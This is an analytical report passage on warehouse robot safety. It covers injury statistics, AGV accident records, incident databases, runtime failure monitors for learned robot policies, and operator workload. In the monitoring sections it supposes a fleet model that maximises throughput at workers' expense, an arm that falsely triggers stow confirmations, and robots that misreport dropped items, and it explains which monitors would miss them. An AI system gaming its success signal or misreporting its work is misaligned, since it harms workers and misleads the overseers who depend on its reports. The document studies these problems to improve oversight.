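The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), written by the committee's Democratic majority staff under Bernie Sanders, attributes Amazon's injuries in general to speed. The staff interviewed 135 workers and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from them, and Amazon supplied another 285 documents. The staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that Amazon's workers had been nearly twice as likely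 to be injured as those at other companies' warehouses in each of the past seven years. The second gap is wider partly because the industry average includes Amazon, which is large enough to raise it.

In 2020 an internal Amazon study called Project Soteria examined two temporary pandemic measures: more time off, and a pause in discipline for people who worked too slowly. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, the study found that both lowered the risk of injury, and its team asked to make them permanent. Company leaders refused, citing a possible effect on productivity.

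Amazon replied that its own economists had found Soteria's methods flawed. It also cited a Washington State case in which a judge, after six weeks of testimony, ruled that the state had not shown Amazon's pace of work to be hazardous. The ruling was upheld on appeal. Amazon says it should be compared with employers that have more than 1,000 workers, because its large warehouses average 1,400. It adds that injury rates fell while deliveries got faster, and attributes the speed to storing goods closer to customers. That is a reasonable answer to the report's title, but it doesn't fully address the argument about pace, because workers may still be picking items faster than before even if shorter distances speed up delivery.

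Amazon reports that from 2019 to 2023, its US rate of recordable injuries (those that need more than basic first aid) fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries with lost time fell by 75%. If lost-time injuries made up more than about 37% of recordable injuries in 2019, then the rate of recordable injuries without lost time rose. For example, if there were 100 recordable injuries in 2019 for a given number of hours worked, 60 of them with lost time, then for the same hours in 2023 there would be 72, 15 of them with lost time. Injuries without lost time would have risen from 40 to 57.

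Such a shift could mean that injuries became milder, or that Amazon moved more injured people to light duty and sent fewer of them home. The Nation (2024) reported that NELP, a labor advocacy group, found that 5.1 of every 100 Amazon employees had an injury that led to a job transfer, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry. An Amazon representative called the reporting categories "subjective".

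Amazon and the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, still disagree about recent progress. Amazon says its worldwide recordable rate improved by 43% over the six years to the end of 2025. The Center calculated that the company's 2024 injury rate was 80% above Amazon's own target for 2025. Neither figure separates robotic sites from the rest.

The difference between a robot hitting a worker and rushing one matters for fleet oversight because the two leave different records. A collision may appear in the telemetry as a protective stop, and the injury report will probably contain the word "robot". A shoulder strain after ten thousand reaches leaves no sign in the telemetry because every robot worked normally, and a keyword search of injury reports would miss it. If a company trained a model managing the fleet to maximize items per hour, and the model learned to keep pods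 queued at every station, the first sign of harm might be a rise in light-duty cases weeks later. To connect those cases to the robots, someone would have to think of comparing the medical log with the robot traffic.

### Accidents with driverless vehicles

Accident reports written by investigators contain details that the statistics leave out. One of the most detailed concerns a death in December 2015 at a water-bottling company in Washington State. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*, a summary of the state's investigation, describes driverless forklifts that navigated using lasers and reflectors. When a sensor detected an obstacle, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until someone removed the obstacle, then restarted automatically.

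Strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks, and other employees said the strips frequently set off the alarms. Investigators believe the victim, a 45-year-old dock coordinator, bent down under the raised forks to pull a strip away. He was outside the sensor's field. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift detected a clear path and lowered its forks onto him. A coworker heard noises over the radio, saw him slumped over the vehicle, and reached the emergency stop only after the forklift had begun to move again.

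The sensor, alarm and restart all worked as designed. The mistake was to assume that nobody was there once the obstacle was gone. The manufacturer's manual told workers to press the emergency stop first, which would have forced a manual restart. The investigators recommended that employers include this step in their procedures and train workers to follow it. A forklift that always required a manual restart would not rely on workers remembering the step, but even a scrap of plastic would leave it idle until someone restarted it.

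Training might not have helped in an earlier case, in which an employee of a Kraft Foods warehouse in Granite City, Illinois, was found dead in 2012 between a laser-guided AGV and a metal rack. MHL News reported that he was responsible for overseeing the site's AGVs. The first reports didn't explain how he came to be there or whether the vehicle had signaled a fault. NIST, the US standards institute, has noted published accounts of other AGV accidents in which the onboard sensors did not detect nearby workers.

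A software change to an automated guided vehicle (AGV) led to an accident on May 24, 2019. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* reproduces and links to OSHA's accident record, number 116785.015. Someone had changed the AGV's software to treat a previously excluded area as "free". A worker was standing in that area, labeling pallets beside the AGV, when it set down a pallet of tiles and pinned her against another pallet, dislocating and fracturing her hip. A coworker tried the emergency stop on the back of the vehicle, but it failed.

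The AGV evidently followed its instructions. Its telemetry could well have shown a normal delivery to a permitted location, with no sign of trouble until someone noticed the woman between the pallets. OSHA's brief summary omits who changed the software, whether anyone walked through the area first, and why the vehicle's sensors did not prevent the accident. The phrase "it failed" could mean that the button was broken or that it worked too slowly to help, and those faults would need quite different repairs. A change to the map of a working fleet needs the same care as a change to the machine, including a check for people in any area that the change opens to the vehicles.

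On June 12, 2021, an employee was working on one automated guided vehicle (AGV) when a second approached and hit his leg with its forks. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* cites OSHA's record 138450.015 for this account and lists the location as not established. OSHA's severe-injury reports include one that is almost certainly about the same accident, since the date, machine and injury match. A copy of that report on a third-party site, RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview*, places the accident at a plastics company in Grandview, Missouri, and adds that the first AGV had stalled.

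That detail matters to a fleet operator because a robot that stops unexpectedly attracts people, which makes it more dangerous for other robots to enter the area. Fleet software that receives an error from one vehicle could slow or reroute the rest. Neither record shows whether this fleet had such a function or whether the worker had closed the aisle by hand.

Other cases show that the label "AGV accident" is a poor guide to what was controlling the vehicle. In March 2019 an employee of the retailer Menard in Eau Claire, Wisconsin, was steering an AGV manually when it swung around and hit another, breaking the employee's leg, according to RecallCheck. The fleet's route planner may have had nothing to do with it. In September 2021 an AGV at a UPS site in Arlington, Texas, was carrying a pole that hit a worker in the chest. RecallCheck's *UPS* shows that OSHA's data classify this as an impact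 by a powered vehicle. They classify the Missouri accident, which also involved an AGV, as an impact by rolling equipment "other than powered vehicle", so a researcher who searched by category would find only one of the two.

### Fires, a sensor inspection and a lawsuit

Some serious failures injure nobody. Ocado, a British online grocer, uses robots that travel on top of a large grid and lift out bins of groceries, and central software directs their traffic. In February 2019, a fire destroyed its warehouse in Andover. Ocado traced it to an electrical fault in a charging unit, which set a robot's plastic lid alight. Better routing could not have prevented that fire. In July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Ocado's site in Erith, near London, and started another fire. Ocado initially reported the collision without explaining it. The cause could have been the routing software, a mechanical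 defect or a robot that had lost its position. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the robots' planned paths and measured positions from the seconds before the crash.

A death in South Korea in November 2023 is closer to what people fear from errors in machine perception. A robot at a produce distribution center in South Gyeongsang Province lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. A man in his forties who worked for the robot's supplier was inspecting its sensor when the arm seized him and pressed him against the conveyor belt. He died in the hospital. Early news reports said the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box.

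This explanation is plausible, but "mistook him for a box" can describe very different programs. A trained network might have classified an image of the man as a box. Or a simple sensor might have detected something blocking a beam, which the program counted as the arrival of a box. The news reports did not establish which it was. Like more than half of the people in Layne's study, the victim was doing maintenance near a robot that could still move, and cutting the power would have protected him in either case.

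In 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company, whose humanoid robots run on a vision-language-action model. He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The complaint is one party's account and doesn't establish that the learned model caused the alleged malfunction. If the incident happened as he describes, it was a warning that injury records would not include, because a damaged refrigerator is not a reportable injury. The public heard about it only because an employment dispute went to court.

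### Incident databases

Several organizations now collect such events in public databases, each with its own rule for what to include. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and it classifies events that could plausibly lead to harm as "AI hazards". The OECD's incident monitor finds cases mainly by searching the news. The Machine Record covers commercial physical robots, whether or not they use AI.

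These rules have odd results for warehouses. The AI Incident Database includes the accident in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in New Jersey, although we learn little about AI from it. The Grandview accident, in which one vehicle of a fleet ran into a person repairing another, might not qualify if engineers had written the AGVs' control rules by hand. An editor would need to know what controlled the vehicles to decide, and OSHA's summary doesn't include that information.

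Relying on the news also leaves out many less serious injuries, because a robot that kills someone makes headlines around the world, while a broken leg in Missouri usually doesn't. The Machine Record partly avoids this problem by accepting a single document from a regulator or court as sufficient. For cases based on news, it requires reports from two independent websites, which keeps out rumors but also excludes real accidents that only one local paper covered.

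Its case pages list the date, location, severity, sector and sources, but have no field for the type of controller, the software version or the number of hours the robots had been running. Anyone comparing learned and hand-written controllers would therefore have to contact each operator, and many would have legal reasons not to answer.

The public record contains almost no reports of near misses, though companies collect them. Amazon employees can report hazards, near misses, incidents and safety ideas through an app called Dragonfly, and the company says it acted on more than 200,000 pieces of feedback from the app in 2023. If one in a thousand concerned a robot that moved unexpectedly, that would be 200 reports in a year, compared with the 23 mobile-robot accidents that Sanders and colleagues found in eight years of OSHA data. Amazon has not published a breakdown, so the real share could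 be much higher or lower.

### What "no known case" means

None of the accidents above has a confirmed link to a learned controller. This is less reassuring the more obstacles there are to recognizing such a case.

If a picking arm run by a vision-language-action model swings wide and breaks a worker's wrist, and an emergency room treats her without admitting her to the hospital, her employer doesn't have to send OSHA a severe-injury report. The employer does have to record the injury in its own log, but if a supervisor writes "struck by machine while clearing a jam", a keyword search for "robot" will miss it. If the supervisor writes "struck by robot", a researcher can find the case but can't tell what kind of policy moved the arm. Even if the supervisor also names the model, an investigator still needs the camera images and the chosen action to show that the policy, rather than a loose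 cable, caused the swing.

The US census of work deaths draws on several kinds of documents, and police and reporters also look into them, so a long series of warehouse deaths caused by robots would be hard to overlook. The absence of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that learned controllers have not killed many warehouse workers. It is much weaker evidence about injuries such as broken wrists, and almost no evidence about near misses. It also comes from a period when few robots ran on foundation models and most humanoids worked behind barriers, so it can't be applied to large fleets that share the floor with people.

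Injury records are the wrong place to look for alignment-relevant behavior, because false reports and delayed stops that hurt nobody could become common without adding a case to any of the injury studies.

Better report forms would improve the data on injuries at little cost. According to Layne, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has been considering a separate code for robots, which would make keyword searches unnecessary. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports should include the robot's model number. For a fleet that receives regular updates, the software version and the date of the last change would be at least as useful. OSHA's record of the 2019 accident mentions the change to the AGV's software only because someone chose to include it.

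## Tests of anomaly detectors on single robots and whole fleets

A runtime monitor should raise an alarm early enough for someone to stop the robot or take over, whereas injury reports and production statistics describe what has already gone wrong. Since 2025, several research groups have built such monitors for vision-language-action models (VLAs) and tested them on robot arms. The best monitors caught most failed attempts at a task but also flagged some successful ones. In a warehouse, where most attempts succeed, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones.

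### How a monitor judges a learned policy

Because a VLA has no written rules to check, a monitor has to look for indirect signs of trouble.

One sign is that the model is in an unfamiliar situation. A VLA turns each camera image into long lists of numbers, called features, and its last layer converts these into movements. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, run the model on its own training demonstrations and record the features just before the last layer. They calculate the mean of these features, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together. While the robot works, they measure how far the current features f are from the mean, using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

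d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The term Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to its feature's usual variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 3 adds (3/1)² = 9 to d² for the first feature but only (3/10)² = 0.09 for the second. If two features normally rise together, the distance also grows when one rises and the other falls, even if each value is ordinary by itself. Researchers had already used this distance in 2018 to detect unusual inputs to image classifiers.

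A robot may handle an unfamiliar situation, such as new packaging, successfully, so Seligmann and colleagues add a measure of whether the robot's successive plans agree. A VLA usually plans a series of movements, carries out the first few, and then makes a new plan from fresh camera images. The end of the old plan therefore overlaps in time with the start of the new one. The overlapping parts roughly agree when a run is going well, but often keep diverging when it is failing.

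The score is the average difference between the gripper positions in the old and new plans, divided by the distance the new plan covers, because a change of 1 cm matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a wide swing. For example, the old plan might put the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm at the next three moments, and the new one at 10, 11 and 12 cm. The average difference is 1 cm and the new plan covers 2 cm, so the score is 0.5.

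A robot may have good reason to change its plan once, so the researchers smooth the score. The latest value counts for 10% and the previous smoothed score for 90%. If the raw score jumped from 0 to 0.5 and stayed there, the smoothed score would reach only 0.26 after seven plans. Smoothing prevents some false alarms but delays real ones. STAC, an earlier method from 2024, compares many sampled plans at each step, which takes too long for a large VLA controlling a robot live. The newer version needs only the plan the robot already makes.

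Neither measure needs examples of failure, but *SAFE* (2025), by Gu, Ju and colleagues, trains a small network to recognize failure using features from both successful and failed runs. Each label applies to a whole run, so if a robot carries a cup correctly for 20 seconds and then drops it, those 20 seconds are also labeled as failure.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, try to correct this without having people mark the moment of failure. They train their network so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one. They also find the sharpest jump in each failed run's score and train the network to give higher scores after the jump than before it. The network can then give the early, normal part of a failed run a low score.

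A monitor can also estimate how much of the task remains. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, label every moment of a successful demonstration with the share of time left, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They then fit a linear formula that estimates this share from the VLA's features. During a run, the monitor compares the estimate with the share that would normally be left:

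score = estimated share left − (1 − t/T)

Here t is the time since the start and T is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 40 seconds on average, a quarter of the task should remain after 30 seconds. If the estimated fraction remaining is 0.6, the score is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, meaning the robot is well behind schedule. Because the score rises over time even if the estimate stays the same, a plain timer would also catch some of the same failures. Comparing the score with a timer would show how much the features add.

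The remaining approach is to have a second model analyze the video. This doesn't rely on the policy's own features, and the second model can in principle judge whether the robot is following its instruction. The main drawback is speed. Park and colleagues tested a general vision-language model with 8 billion parameters on simulated runs. It took 2.3 seconds per judgment, while their own monitor took 0.001 seconds and was more accurate. Bhardwaj and colleagues had better results with Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model built to judge robot videos. After further training on their tasks, it separated successful from failed simulated runs about as well as their own method, but took about half a second per judgment.

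A smaller video model can be much faster. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector that judges the current camera images in about 10 milliseconds. It combines the detector with a predictor that uses the robot's next planned movements to estimate what the detector's internal summary of the scene will be after them. This lets the monitor raise an alarm before the robot carries out the plan. To check that the predictor used the planned movements, the researchers swapped in plans from other runs of the same task. Balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm) fell from 76% to 67%.

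### Setting the alarm threshold

All these methods produce a score and need a threshold for triggering an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from successful runs. In the simplest version, the operator collects n successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. To keep the false alarm rate at or below a limit α, the operator uses the peak at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

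Seligmann and colleagues used 20 successful runs and a limit of 5%, so the position is 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, which rounds up to 20, and the threshold is the highest of the 20 peaks. A new successful run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any rank among the 21, so it has a 1 in 21 chance, or 4.8%, of exceeding the other 20 and causing a false alarm. With such a small sample, one odd run can set the threshold so high that the monitor misses many failures. Seligmann and colleagues saw this happen with some methods on some tasks.

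A single threshold also ignores the fact that scores may normally rise during difficult parts of a task. Park and colleagues, like the SAFE researchers, use a threshold that changes over the run. They set it as follows:

1. Set aside successful runs that played no part in training, and split them into a smaller and a larger group.
2. At each moment t, average the scores of the smaller group to get μ(t).
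3. Leave out the most extreme runs in that group and find how far the others stray from the average at that moment. The largest gap is σ(t).
4. For each run in the larger group, find the highest value of (score − μ(t)) / σ(t) at any moment.
5. Choose h so that a share 1 − α of these values is no higher than h. The threshold is μ(t) + h × σ(t).

If the average score at some moment is 0.2, σ is 0.1 and h is 1.5, the monitor raises an alarm at 0.35.

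The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run with a calibration run would not change the probabilities. In practice, the robot, the policy and the mix of tasks have to stay much the same. This assumption fails whenever a supplier changes its packaging, a suction cup wears out or a developer updates the model. Updates can be especially disruptive for monitors that read the model's internal features. SAFE needed separate detectors for two versions of the same kind of model because their features differed.

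SAFE also tested cases where the assumption fails, by calibrating on familiar tasks and then testing on new ones. The false alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit in three of its five test settings.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over the calibration sets an operator might collect. With 20 runs, there is a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% chance that all of them fall in the lowest 90% of possible scores. In that case the real false alarm rate is above 10%, although the operator asked for 5%. More calibration runs reduce this risk, and a warehouse could collect thousands.

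The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures. A monitor that gave every run a random score would meet a 5% limit on false alarms but detect only about 5% of failures.

### What the tests found

The studies measure success in different ways. Ranking accuracy in the table below is the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one; guessing would score 50%. The figures in the table from Bhardwaj and colleagues apply this measure to single moments instead of whole runs. The run counts for SAFE and for Park and colleagues include the runs used to train their monitors.

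| Study | Real-robot test | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Franka arm, 13 tasks, 780 runs | 87% ranking accuracy | 64% ranking accuracy |
| Park and colleagues | xArm 6, 8 tasks in two groups, 320 runs | 97% balanced accuracy in both groups | 91% and 97% balanced accuracy |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Franka arm, 6 tasks, 120 test runs | 78% ranking accuracy | 81% ranking accuracy |
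| Seligmann and colleagues | 6 tasks, about 80 runs each, two VLAs | 33–100% of failures detected, 0–33% false alarms | Not part of the test |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 tasks | 71–90% balanced accuracy | Not part of the test |

Unseen tasks matter most for a general-purpose robot, because its operator will keep giving it jobs that the monitor's developers never tried. On these tasks, the SAFE detector was only moderately better than guessing on the real arm but did better in simulation, where it scored about 78%. The researchers suspect that failures on their real tasks had little in common.

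Park and colleagues' results are much stronger but rest on less data. Each group had three familiar tasks and one unseen task, which had 40 runs. The tasks within a group were similar: a monitor might train on placing a yellow cube in a container and then be tested on a green one. In simulation, the same method reached 83% and 89% balanced accuracy on unseen tasks in one benchmark, but only 71% in another.

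Bhardwaj and colleagues' results varied widely across the six tasks, with a ranking accuracy of 92% for moving an open bag of candy and 26% for pouring coffee beans. A result below 50% means that the monitor usually rated moments after a spill as healthier than normal ones. The researchers point out that beans can spill even when the robot moves normally, and that the spill may cover only a small part of the image. The reported average of 78% is higher than the simple average of the six tasks, 72%.

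Seligmann and colleagues report detection and false alarms separately, which is more useful to an operator. Their combined monitor raises an alarm if either the feature distance or the disagreement between plans is too high. With a VLA called X-VLA, it detected 52% to 100% of failures, depending on the task. With Pi0.5, the model from the Siemens trial, the range was 33% to 89%. This comparison leaves out one task whose published figures are identical for both models, probably because of a copying error.

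The lowest figure came from a task called Mixer, which required the robot to follow language instructions. An older method that samples 32 plans at each step caught 77% of the failures there, but it was too slow to run live. The new monitor adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

Some of the false alarm rates are based on very few successful runs. The 17% rate for X-VLA on Mixer probably represents one false alarm in six successful runs, since only about 11% of the test runs succeeded. The 0% rate on another task seems to come from just one or two successful runs. The highest rate, 33%, is based on several dozen successful runs of Pi0.5 on a drawer task. The researchers had set a 5% limit there for each of the two measures, which should have kept the combined rate to about 10% at most. A change of task can't explain the excess, because the calibration runs were drawn at random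 from the same task.

Warning time is harder to summarize because a monitor can always warn earlier by raising more alarms. In Liu and colleagues' simulated tests, one older method raised its first alarm after 16% of a failed run on average, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. ReAP averaged 80% balanced accuracy across four simulated settings, and its first alarm came after 41% of a failed run on average. The average alarm time counts each missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run.

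With a 5% false alarm rate, Bhardwaj and colleagues' monitor caught 19% of simulated failures by halfway through the run and 64% by the end. On average, it caught these failures 60% of the way through the run. In a 40-second task, that would be after 24 seconds, when a robot may already have dropped the item.

Park and colleagues compared the timing of their alarms with the moment the failure began. They used GPT-5.2 to mark this moment in videos of simulated runs, and four researchers who checked a sample agreed with 91% of its judgments. On average, the alarm came before the marked moment by 2% to 8% of the run's length.

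Very early alarms can be misleading. In one simulated test, the SAFE detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, before the robot had done much. It had probably learned to recognize difficult starting scenes. This is useful for sending hard jobs to a person, but it isn't evidence that the detector can spot misbehavior. The benchmark also ended successful runs as soon as the robot finished but always continued failed ones to the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would have scored perfectly. The researchers noticed this flaw and corrected for it.

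### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor's usefulness depends on how often failures occur, which statisticians call the base rate. Amazon's stowing robots had defects in 4.83% of attempts. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of such defects and has a false alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 attempts it would raise:

- 4,830 × 0.90 = 4,347 real alarms;
- 95,170 × 0.05 ≈ 4,759 false alarms.

About 48% of the alarms point to real defects. The monitor would still be helpful, because a worker who checked every alarm would find most of the defects by inspecting about 9% of the attempts.

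The same monitor would raise far more false alarms for each real one if the behavior were rare. If a controller did something dangerous or deceptive once in 100,000 runs, the monitor would produce an average of about 5,000 false alarms and 0.9 real ones over those runs. Only about one alarm in 5,600 would be real, and a person would have to check every alarm carefully to find the real ones.

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000 normal runs. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in testing, its developers would need more than 300,000 normal runs to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. A busy warehouse could supply that many runs, but the laboratory tests include at most a few hundred.

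This problem can be easy to miss in laboratory results because the test sets contain so many failures. On a task called Kitchen, Seligmann and colleagues' monitor caught every failure with X-VLA but also raised false alarms on 14% of successful runs. Even so, 93% of its alarms were real, because about two thirds of the test runs had failed. If only 4.83% had failed, about 27% of the alarms would have been real at the same detection and false alarm rates.

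Balanced accuracy also doesn't show what share of a monitor's alarms are real. A monitor with 98% detection and a 15% false alarm rate has nearly the same balanced accuracy, about 91.5%, as one with 88% detection and a 5% false alarm rate. At Amazon's defect rate, 25% of the first monitor's alarms would be real, compared with 47% of the second's. Park and colleagues averaged their results over false alarm limits of 15%, 20% and 25%, which would be high for a warehouse that makes thousands of picks a day.

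Operators can reduce false alarms by checking runs in stages. A monitor that uses little compute could flag 5% of runs, and a slower video model could then review only those. If the two made mistakes independently and each had a 5% false alarm rate, both would flag only 0.25% of normal runs. Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since a shiny bag or a blocked camera view could mislead both. Requiring two alarms also means that a failure goes unreported if either monitor misses it.

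### Comparing robots across a fleet

None of the five groups tested its monitor on a fleet of robots, and none used data from a commercial warehouse fleet. Amazon's DeepFleet did use such data, but it measured how well its models forecast traffic, not whether the forecasts could identify a faulty robot. For comparison, SAFE included an older method from a 2024 paper on robot fleets, which sorts features into clusters and measures how far a new feature is from them. On SAFE's single real arm, this method did no better than guessing on unseen tasks.

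In a fleet, many similar robots do similar work, so an overseer can compare each robot with its peers and look for outliers. Suppose 50 arms each make 1,000 picks a day and normally drop 4% of the items, or 40 a day. If the drops are independent, chance moves the daily count up or down by about 6 (the standard deviation, √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96)). An arm that drops 80 items in a day stands out immediately. One that drops 50 a day takes longer to detect, but after ten days it will have dropped about 500 items instead of 400, and the standard deviation over ten days is only about 20.

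This partly avoids the base-rate problem, because the overseer judges thousands of runs together and doesn't have to be right about each one. It works for faults that change how often something happens, such as a worn suction cup, but is much less useful for a rare behavior that any arm might show. If the behavior occurs once in 100,000 runs, these 50 arms together will show it about once every two days, but each arm will show it only about once every 100 days, so no arm stands out.

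The peers also have to be comparable, because an arm that receives more soft toys will drop more items even if it works perfectly. In a large fleet, some robots will look strange by chance. If an overseer flags every robot more than three standard deviations above the average, a fleet of 2,000 healthy robots will produce two or three alarms a day.

Peer comparison cannot detect a common-mode failure, in which every robot has the same fault. If an update doubles the drop rate of all 50 arms in a fleet, the fleet average also doubles, and each arm still matches its peers. If the update has reached only 40 of the arms, the ten healthy ones may look like the outliers. This seriously limits peer comparison in fleets that run on a shared foundation model.

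An operator can reduce the problem fairly simply by installing an update on a few robots first and using the rest as a control group, or by comparing the fleet with its own records from before the update. Both methods depend on accurate data. If an update causes the arms to report dropped items as stowed, the recorded drop rate will fall, and the updated robots will look better than the others. An overseer should therefore investigate unusually good results too, for instance by counting the items on the shelves by hand.

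A monitor can also use a traffic forecast to predict where each robot should be and raise an alarm if a robot is somewhere else. Seligmann and colleagues tested a single-robot version, which predicts an arm's next position and gripper state from its recent movements, and it did somewhat worse on average than their own monitor. DeepFleet's forecasts of individual robots' paths are probably too imprecise to monitor a fleet this way.

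Robots in traffic also affect one another. If one stops in a busy aisle, dozens behind it will deviate from their forecasts, although only one has a fault. The number of alarms would then be a poor measure of the number of faulty robots, and an overseer would need to know which robot deviated first. Conformal calibration also becomes harder, because a single traffic jam can affect many of the trips in the calibration data.

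Unlike peer comparison, a forecast can reveal a fault that the whole fleet shares, if the model was trained on data recorded before the fault began. Developers who retrain the model on newer data could keep the older version for comparison, but the older version would also raise alarms about legitimate changes to the floor or the software.

### What counts as a failure

In the SAFE data, a run is a failure if the robot doesn't accomplish its task, and the other studies also label runs by whether they succeed. This definition is sensible for researchers who want robots to finish more tasks, but it doesn't count a run as a failure when the robot finishes the task in a way its operator would not accept.

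The arm described earlier has learned to trigger the stow confirmation whether or not the parcel is in the compartment. If developers label runs by that signal, the false stows count as successes. Some of them may then end up in the calibration set, and the monitor would learn to treat this movement as normal. Human labelers who look inside the compartment would catch the false stows. They might still accept a run in which the arm stowed the parcel by crushing the box next to it, unless their instructions mentioned damage.

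Bhardwaj and colleagues come closest to covering such cases. Four of their six real tasks include a condition on how the robot does the job, such as moving an open bag without spilling its contents, or picking up one spoon without pushing another off the plate. Their monitor did well on two of these tasks and poorly on the two that involved coffee. However, the violations were accidental, and the researchers did not train a policy to break the conditions on purpose.

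These monitors may miss a policy that consistently does the wrong thing, because its plans can agree with each other and its features can stay close to those in the training data. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores an instruction. Bhardwaj and colleagues designed their monitor to ignore robots that are ahead of schedule, so it would not flag one that finished early by skipping a step.

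A model that watches the video could look for forbidden methods if someone told it what they were. To measure how well this works, researchers would need recordings of robots completing tasks by these methods, with separate labels for the result and the method.

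## Experiments on people who supervise many robots

An alarm is useful only if someone is free to respond, understands what has gone wrong and can fix it. Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise range from about two to more than a hundred. The number depends largely on what each robot needs from the person and how quickly the person notices it.

### The people who step in

Some of this work takes place on the warehouse floor. Amazon lists robotic floor monitors, flow control specialists and reliability maintenance engineers among the jobs that its robots have created. In Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter*, an "amnesty technician" at a fulfillment center in Kent describes keeping the floor clear so that the robots never stop moving. His vest signals nearby robots to stop. Amazon says 25 to 30 people per shift wear such vests at a California site,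 but the ratio of workers to robots can't be calculated without the number of robots there. BTW Media's *Amazon robotics at one million machines* notes that Amazon's financial filings don't list the cost of recovery labor separately.

Plus One Robotics, which makes vision software for parcel-picking arms, employs remote operators called crew chiefs. When the software's confidence in a pick falls below a threshold, a crew chief looks at the camera image and tells the arm which parcel to take. Chief executive Erik Nieves said in Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* that this usually takes about six seconds. The company claims in *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief* that one person can control 20 or more robots.

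Those two company figures imply a limit on how often the arms can ask for help. A crew chief who did nothing else could answer ten six-second requests a minute. Nieves said parcel arms each make at least 25 picks a minute, so 20 arms make at least 500 and could ask for help with at most 2% of them. He said arms that handle single items make seven picks a minute, which would put the limit at about 7%. Amazon's Vulcan, which does a harder job, found no safe option for 19% of its pick requests.

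Symbotic, whose mobile robots work inside a large storage structure, lets remote operators replay a stalled robot's attempt to recover and then guide it along ten axes of motion. Symbotic's *Teleoperations* says this can correct nearly 90% of recovery situations. For the rest, staff must shut down a section and go in, which exposes them to the risks of maintenance work. The company doesn't report how often its robots stall.

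A ratio of robots to remote operators can also leave out people on site. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots on city streets, found human operators quietly following machines that companies presented as autonomous, a practice it calls "staged autonomy". A warehouse that counted its crew chiefs but not its floor technicians would similarly understate how many people its robots need.

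### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, developed the measure in the early 2000s. It uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up:

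fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot runs for 9 minutes alone and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can handle 10 robots (9/1 + 1), attending to the other nine while the first works. A robot company interviewed by Robotics & Automation News (2026) recommended designing systems to run for at least an hour between interventions. With one-minute fixes, the same formula would allow 61 such robots per person.

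But the person in the first example never gets a break, and the ten robots have to fail neatly in turn. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. That would already reduce the ten robots to seven. They also added waiting time to the formula:

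fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the 9 minutes and the 1 minute are averages and the actual times vary at random (following exponential distributions), queueing theory gives an average wait of about 2 minutes with ten robots. With that wait, the formula gives 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4 robots. But four robots would wait less than 2 minutes, because fewer of them would need the person's attention at once, so four is too low. When the calculation is repeated for different fleet sizes, the formula's result matches the assumed fleet size at about six robots, with an average wait of 43 seconds.

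Robots wait longer when failures cluster. If a bad update stops all ten robots at once and each takes one minute to fix, the last one waits 9 minutes and the average wait is 4.5 minutes, which lowers the formula's result to 2.6. A shared foundation model makes such common-mode failures more likely, and they may take more than a minute per robot to fix.

Average workloads can be deceptively low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, uses tests of a single robot to estimate that ten would take up 8.5% to 31% of one operator's time, depending on the task. According to the paper, these averages don't limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long a robot waits.

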